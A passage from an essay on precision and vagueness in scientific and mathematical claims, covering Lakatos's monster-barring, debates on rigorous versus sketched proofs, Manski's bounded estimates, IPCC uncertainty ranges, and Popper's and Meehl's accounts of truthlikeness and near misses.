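These shapes refute the formula only if they are polyhedra, and when mathematicians first encountered them, nothing had settled whether they were. On Fine's account of vague words, "all polyhedra satisfy V − E + F = 2" was then neither true nor false, because some reasonable definitions of "polyhedron" include the hollow cube and others exclude all such shapes.

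One student, Delta, defends the formula by calling each new shape a monster, not a polyhedron. When the hollow cube appears, he says that a polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. After the picture frame appears, he adds that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. No such plane exists for a point in the middle of the frame's hole. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Like post-hoc precision in psychology, it narrows the claim after the counterexample appears.

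Each of Delta's definitions is exact, and none is wrong as a definition, but nobody could have predicted the next one. If he keeps redefining "polyhedron", it will eventually mean "a shape for which the formula holds", and the formula will then be irrefutable but have no content.

To be safe, other students restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The restricted formula is true, but it excludes more solids than necessary. An L-shaped block has a dent, yet it satisfies the original formula, since 12 corners − 18 edges + 8 faces = 2.

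The teacher prefers to ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. If we remove one face of the hollow cube, the inner surface is still closed, so we cannot stretch the cube flat. The picture frame without a face will not lie flat either, so both break step 1. The small cube on the big one breaks step 2 because it stands in the middle of a face and turns that face into a ring. A line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge adds an edge without dividing the ring in two, so the total changes.

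The teacher then writes the broken steps into the theorem as conditions. The formula holds for polyhedra that can lie flat once we remove a face, and whose faces have no holes. Lakatos calls this lemma incorporation (a lemma is a step in a proof). Like monster-barring, it narrows the claim, but the conditions come from the proof, and we can check them without counting a shape's corners. The L-shaped block satisfies them. They also explain why the frame fails, and later mathematicians built on this explanation. For a single closed surface whose faces have no holes, V − E + F is 2 minus twice the number of tunnels, which gives 0 for the frame. The hollow cube has two such surfaces, and each contributes 2.

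Klee and Walkup's treatment of Hirsch's conjecture was somewhere between these methods. Like the cautious students, they restricted the conjecture to a class of shapes where it still seemed to be true. They did not bar a monster, because they accepted that their infinite region was a polyhedron. Santos found 43 years later that the conjecture was false for the smaller class too, so restricting a conjecture protects it only if it is true of the cases that remain.

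### Sketched proofs and checked proofs

A proof can be vague, just as a theorem can. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in *Theoretical Mathematics* about mathematicians who announced results based on intuition or a sketched argument. Critics cannot point to the mistake in a step that nobody has written down. But others are reluctant to write it down, because the credit has already gone to whoever announced the result. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label such work as conjecture and to share the credit with those who later proved it. Frankenhuis and colleagues proposed a similar rule for psychology, that authors should declare when their theories are vague.

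One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, who had announced a far-reaching theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a full proof. Thurston replied in 1994, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it, and that proofs are only part of this. Earlier in his career he had published complete proofs in a different field, and other mathematicians had left that field because they thought he would soon solve everything. With three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on teaching people the ideas, and they went on to prove many more theorems. In his view, mathematicians trust a result mainly because experts have thought hard about its ideas, and seldom because anyone has checked every step.

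The two sides were partly arguing about different goods, rigour and understanding, and the Riemann proof separates them more clearly than either side could have in the 1990s. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant. There was no paper for people to read, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Every step is explicit, so the proof meets any standard of rigour that Jaffe and Quinn could have set, but Thurston would have found almost nothing in it to help him understand why the hypothesis is true. On the narrower question of refutation, Jaffe and Quinn had the better case, because a critic can attack a step only once somebody has stated it.

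Making every step of a proof exact still leaves one possible gap, between the theorem in the code and the theorem people had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people encoding a theorem wrongly, so that Lean verifies something nobody meant to prove. Two of the four criteria in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) address this risk, since they concern the statement and not the proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

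### The problem Erdős wrote down

People may not notice the gap in a lesser-known problem until someone has a proof. In the 1990s, Erdős asked whether we can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of several given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. The bases must all be at least 3, and if we subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, the sum must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

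In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the question to Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, and within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted. The answer is yes, for a simple reason. Any base to the power 0 is 1, so the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The powers of a base d that come before some number x on the list add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the reciprocals 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So each number on the list is at most 1 greater than the sum of those before it. We can make every whole number from a list that starts at 1 and has this property.

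But the question that Erdős and his co-authors meant to ask leaves out the 1s. Without them the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and we cannot make 5, 6 or 8. It is much harder to decide whether such gaps eventually stop. The bases must also have no common factor above 1, because if they were all even, for example, every sum would be even. Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and that this made it a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle answered the question as written.

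The wording of Erdős's question was exact, and so was the proof. The intended question stayed open because the proof was about a different question, not because of vagueness or an unstated constant. Anyone who had read only "solved" in a list of results would have been misled.

Gasarch found the same gap in one of his own forecasts. In January 2026 he thought that mathematicians would prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about the limits of efficient algorithms, by 2046. The proof came about seven months later. He describes himself as "right literally but wrong really", because "by 2046" includes 2026 but he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years.

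## When is an imprecise claim the better one?

Popper preferred theories that are easy to refute, but he thought it was a waste of time to make claims as precise as possible. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he calls precision a false ideal and advises never being "more precise than the problem situation demands".

### As precise as the problem demands

Popper was arguing mainly against philosophers who want to define their terms exactly before using them. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had required a definition to settle, for every object, whether the concept applies to it. Popper replied that a definition uses other words, which would need sharp boundaries too, and so on back to words that nobody has defined. Those words have either an ordinary meaning, which is never very exact, or a meaning that comes from the theory they appear in, and people can usually interpret a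 theory in more than one way. So no concept has the boundary Frege wanted, though "thirty pence" is still exact enough for buying a kettle.

Karl Popper valued extra precision only as a means to an end, usually making a theory easier to test or criticise. Suppose a geneticist claims that tall fathers have taller sons than short fathers do. She can compare the sons of men over 1.90 metres with the sons of men under 1.65 metres without deciding where "tall" begins. Defining it as "over 1.8537 metres" would not help her critics test the claim. But if a rival claimed that the effect appears only in fathers over 1.85 metres, she would need exact heights for fathers near that boundary to test that claim.

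Popper recommended waiting until a misunderstanding arises or is foreseeable, and then rewording the claim just enough to prevent it. This advice fits with his demand for testable theories because a narrower prediction excludes more results, whereas a narrower definition may exclude nothing that anyone was going to observe. He also doubted that people can tell in advance which words will need sharpening. He argued that before Einstein ran into a particular problem in physics, nobody trying to make "simultaneous" more precise would have hit on Einstein's analysis of it.

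Popper doesn't discuss there how waiting can invite post-hoc precision, if the misunderstanding comes to light only after the results are in.

### Buying precision with assumptions

Even when a problem requires a precise answer, the evidence may not support one. The economist Charles Manski studies what researchers can conclude when some of the data they need are missing. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) restates what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, the principle that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Duhem and Rescher described a similar trade-off, but Manski's law is about the assumptions that make a claim precise.

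*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives an example from Utah, where judges could choose whether to confine young male offenders. They confined 11% of them, and 23% of those they confined did not offend again within two years. Suppose the state wants to know what share would stay out of trouble if judges had to confine everyone. If u is the unknown share among the other 89%, the answer is

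0.11 × 0.23 + 0.89 × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer lies between about 3% and 92%. Records of a million offenders would not narrow this range much if judges still confined only 11% of them, because nobody would know how the rest would have behaved after confinement. Any narrower answer needs an assumption:

| Assumption about the 89% whom judges did not confine | Share who would not reoffend if all were confined |
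|---|---|
| none | 3% to 92% |
| after confinement, they would have done at least as well as those whom judges did confine | 23% to 92% |
| judges chose whom to confine at random | 23% |

The middle assumption is plausible if judges tended to confine the boys most likely to reoffend anyway. The random one is hard to believe, but only it gives a single number. The records can neither support nor contradict it, because it concerns what would have happened to unconfined boys if they had been confined. The state could test the 23% by confining everyone, or a random sample, but until then the figure's precision comes from an untested assumption.

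A figure has false precision when it is more exact than the evidence and any credible assumptions allow. Manski calls reporting such figures "incredible certitude" and blames incentives, since scientists reward strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, recommends starting with the data alone and adding assumptions one at a time. People who disagree about Utah's judges can at least agree on the range of 3% to 92%, and then argue about the assumptions that narrow it.

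The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a cautious calculation of this kind for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought its margins were too wide to be useful, which was a reasonable worry. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how wide they can get. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the New York Times and Siena College tried to reach more than 113,000 American voters, and 1,532 of them (about 1.4%) took part. Leaving out the undecided, 54.4% of those who took part preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

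| Assumption about the 98.6% who did not take part | Trump's share | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.1% | ± 49.3 |
| between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | ± 19.7 |
| they favour Trump by up to 10 points less than the participants do | 49.5% | ± 5.1 |
| they have the same preferences as the participants | 54.4% | ± 1.3 |

Each margin is the typical size of the error in the worst case that its assumption allows. Newspapers usually print a margin meant to cover 95% of samples, which would be ± 2.5 in the last row. Trump is clearly ahead only on the last assumption. The first row is almost certainly right, but it would be just as right about a poll in which nearly every participant supported Biden.

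But pollsters do know something about people who don't answer, because elections test their methods. In 2018, Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared more than 4,000 American polls with election results. The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the printed margins implied but far less than 49. That supports an assumption close to the third row, at least while the people who refuse to answer resemble those who refused in the past. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes both incredible certitude, which relies on information nobody has, and nihilism, which ignores credible information.

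Imprecise claims can also combine to produce a precise one. Manski imagines three doctors whose records, with no assumptions about missing outcomes, put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The answer would be the same without the 40–70% range, even though it is the narrowest. If the second range had been 20–45%, it would not have overlapped with 50–100%. Together, those two ranges would have refuted the assumption that the doctors' patients have the same chance, though neither could have refuted it alone.

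### Several claims from the same evidence

Scientists don't have to choose one degree of precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes several estimates of climate sensitivity, which is how much the earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its 2021 report gave four:

| Claim about climate sensitivity | Wording | Probability that the wording stands for |
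|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | best estimate | none |
| 2.5 to 4 °C | likely | at least 66% |
| 2 to 5 °C | very likely | at least 90% |
| above 1.5 °C | virtually certain | at least 99% |

Each claim entails the ones below it. A sensitivity of 4.5 °C would fall outside the likely range but inside the very likely one, and the claim "above 1.5 °C" would still be true. Someone reading only "2 to 5 °C" would not learn that the middle of the range is much more probable than its ends, while someone reading only "3 °C" might not plan for any other value.

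More evidence does not always justify a narrower range, so precision is a poor measure of progress. In 2007 the IPCC's likely range for the long-term warming from doubling atmospheric CO2 was 2 to 4.5 °C, with a best estimate of about 3 °C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5 °C and gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence disagreed. The new estimate was less precise, but it reflected that disagreement honestly.

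Researchers often average climate models to get a single figure. Manski is suspicious of the usual reason, that the average is more accurate than the models are on average. Suppose one model gives 2 °C and another 5 °C, and the truth is 3 °C. The squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, while the squared error of the average model, 3.5 °C, is 0.25. But whatever the truth is, the squared error of the average model can never exceed the models' average squared error, so this comparison is no evidence that the models are good. Manski would keep several credible models and choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever of them is right.

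In 2017, the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill examined how the IPCC states uncertainty. The panel uses one scale for probability and another for confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. On the philosophers' account, a scientist who needs more confidence has to take more probability estimates seriously, so the stated range widens. With invented figures, the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4 °C might be 10% to 20% at medium confidence and 5% to 35% at high confidence.

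Which range to use then depends on the stakes. A town choosing when to repaint its beach huts can rely on the medium-confidence range. A country designing a flood barrier to last a century has more to lose, so it should use the high-confidence range and take the 35% seriously. Both decisions use the same evidence, and neither range is the right choice for every decision.

This gives scientists a reason to report a finding at several levels of confidence, and it lets the people who will bear the consequences decide how cautious to be. The 2021 report did something like this with the range "2 to 5 °C", giving the lower end high confidence and the upper end only medium confidence. On Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's account, someone who needed high confidence at the upper end too would have to raise the figure above 5 °C or accept a probability lower than 90%. However, "high confidence" has no number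 attached, so two teams of experts may apply different standards for it.

### Is a near miss worth more than a safe answer?

Manski's ranges and the IPCC's have a good chance of containing the truth. A claim that misses can still be useful, though. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, but an old guidebook will give 324, its height before engineers put up a new antenna in 2022. "324 metres" is now false, and "between 1 and 1,000 metres" is true. Nearly anyone who wanted to know the height would rather have the false answer. (A drone pilot who planned to cross the top at 327 metres would not.)

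Popper needed a way of saying this about theories, because he thought that science makes progress even when it replaces one false theory with another. In 1963 he proposed a definition of truthlikeness, or closeness to the truth, based on what follows from a theory. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if

- A has every true consequence that B has,
- B has every false consequence that A has, and
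- at least one of them has a consequence of the relevant kind that the other lacks.

By this definition, "330 metres" is closer to the truth than "324 metres", because everything true that follows from 324 also follows from 330, and nothing false follows from 330. But the definition does not rank "324 metres" against "between 1 and 1,000 metres", because the figure of 324 metres has both true consequences that the range lacks, such as "over 300 metres", and false ones, such as "under 325 metres".

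In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved something worse, that the definition never ranks one false theory above another. Their proof works for any theories, but the tower is enough to show how it goes. Suppose we try to show that "324 metres" is closer to the truth than "200 metres". There are two ways to do it, and both fail:

1. We could point to a true consequence that only 324 has, such as "over 300 metres". But 324 also has the false consequence "under 325 metres". Joining them gives "between 300 and 325 metres", which is false and follows from 324 but not from 200. So 324 has a false consequence that 200 lacks, which the definition does not allow.
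2. We could point to a false consequence that only 200 has, such as "under 250 metres". But then consider "either under 250 metres or at least 325". This is true, because the tower is 330 metres, and it follows from 200 but not from 324. So 200 has a true consequence that 324 lacks, which the definition does not allow either.

Every false theory has some false consequence that works the way "under 325 metres" does, so under Popper's definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than any other theory. The definition could not even rank Newton's theory above the idea that angels push the planets. Popper accepted that the definition had failed.

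### Measuring the distance to the truth

Tichý, Risto Hilpinen, Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie took a different approach. They asked how similar the possibilities that a claim allows are to what is actually the case. Tichý and Oddie averaged the distances. If we treat every height in a range equally, the tower gives:

| Claim | True or false | Average distance from 330 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 320 to 340 metres | true | 5 metres |
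| 324 metres | false | 6 metres |
| 200 metres | false | 130 metres |
| 1 to 1,000 metres | true | 279 metres |

This matches most people's judgement. The guidebook's false figure is far better than the true but very wide range, and a true claim beats it only if it is also fairly narrow. A true range centred on 330 metres, for example, can extend no more than about 12 metres either way.

Under averaging, adding a false alternative to a true claim can bring it closer to the truth. If the true figure is 330 metres, "330 or 500 metres" has an average distance from the truth of 85 metres, while "330, 340 or 500 metres" has one of 60. Niiniluoto combined distances differently to avoid results like this.

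Miller's objection applies to the whole approach. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says that it is cold, rainy and windy, and Ben says that it is cold, dry and still. Ann makes one mistake and Ben makes three, so Ann seems closer to the truth. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. If we describe the weather by whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, Ann makes three mistakes and Ben makes one, so Ben seems closer to the truth.

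| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If we describe the weather as hot or cold, Minnesotan or not, and Arizonan or not, Ann makes three mistakes and Ben makes one. The new words can express everything the old ones can, since "rainy" means "hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan". So who is closer to the truth depends on which set of words we choose, and there is no logical reason to prefer either.

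Defenders reply that some properties are more basic than others, and that "Minnesotan" is an artificial combination of temperature and rain. That seems right about the weather. The reply is less helpful in a new science, where a measure of progress would be most useful but people may not yet know which properties are basic.

The objection is milder for a claim about one quantity. On any scale that keeps heights in order, 324 metres is closer to the true height of 330 than 200 is. The choice of scale can change which estimate is closer only when one is too high and the other too low. If one guidebook gave 220 metres and another 450, the first would be closer by subtraction (110 metres out against 120), and the second by ratio (wrong by a factor of 1.36 against 1.5).

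### Credit for near misses

Scientists can't calculate how far a theory is from the truth unless they already know the truth. They can check how well its predictions have done, and Meehl thought they should give credit for predictions that came close. His 1967 paradox was that significance tests are easy to pass for psychologists who predict only a direction. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) considers when it is reasonable to keep a theory that has failed a test.

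Paul Meehl used truthlikeness without a formal definition, by comparing theories with newspaper reports. If a report of a car accident gets one driver's middle name wrong, nobody calls it false. If it gets the driver's whole name and the street wrong, it is poor journalism but still has some truth in it. On his view, amending a theory is justified when it has predicted things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory had no truth in it. Such a prediction can be exactly right or a near miss.

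Meehl judged the size of a miss against the range of values that people would have thought possible without the theory, which he called the *Spielraum* (German for "room to play"). A blog summary of Meehl's paper gives an example where a result can fall anywhere from −1 to 1. One theory predicts a value above 0, another predicts 0.1 to 0.3, and the result is 0.4. The first theory is right and the second is wrong, but the second allowed only a tenth of the possible values and missed by a twentieth of the range.

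Meehl also suggested a rough index:

score = (1 − width of prediction ÷ *Spielraum*) × (1 − size of miss ÷ *Spielraum*)

The directional theory scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the narrow one scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. For the tower, if any height up to 1,000 metres was possible, "324 metres" scores 0.99 and "between 1 and 1,000 metres" scores close to 0.

The index is less convincing for poor guesses. A number picked blindly between 0 and 1,000 would score 0.72 on average for the tower, whereas the true claim "over 300 metres" scores only 0.3. This is because any single number gets full marks for narrowness and loses little for missing unless it is very far out. The idea of a strange coincidence works better if we ask how often luck would do as well. A blind guess would come within 6 metres of the truth only about 1% of the time. A range of width 0.2, placed at random between −1 and 1, would come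 as close to 0.4 as the narrow theory did about 22% of the time, and a random direction would be right half the time. The narrow theory still does better, but by much less than its score suggests.

The credit a near miss deserves also depends on what people already knew. If everyone had known that the tower was between 320 and 340 metres tall, a blind guess in that range would be within 6 metres of the truth 60% of the time, so "324 metres" would deserve little credit.

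Newton's theory explains about 532 of the roughly 575 arcseconds that Mercury's perihelion moves each century, which makes it a near miss in Meehl's sense. Its prediction was false, whereas a theory that said only "the perihelion moves forward" would have been true. But only Newton's theory gave astronomers reason to think they had nearly everything right.
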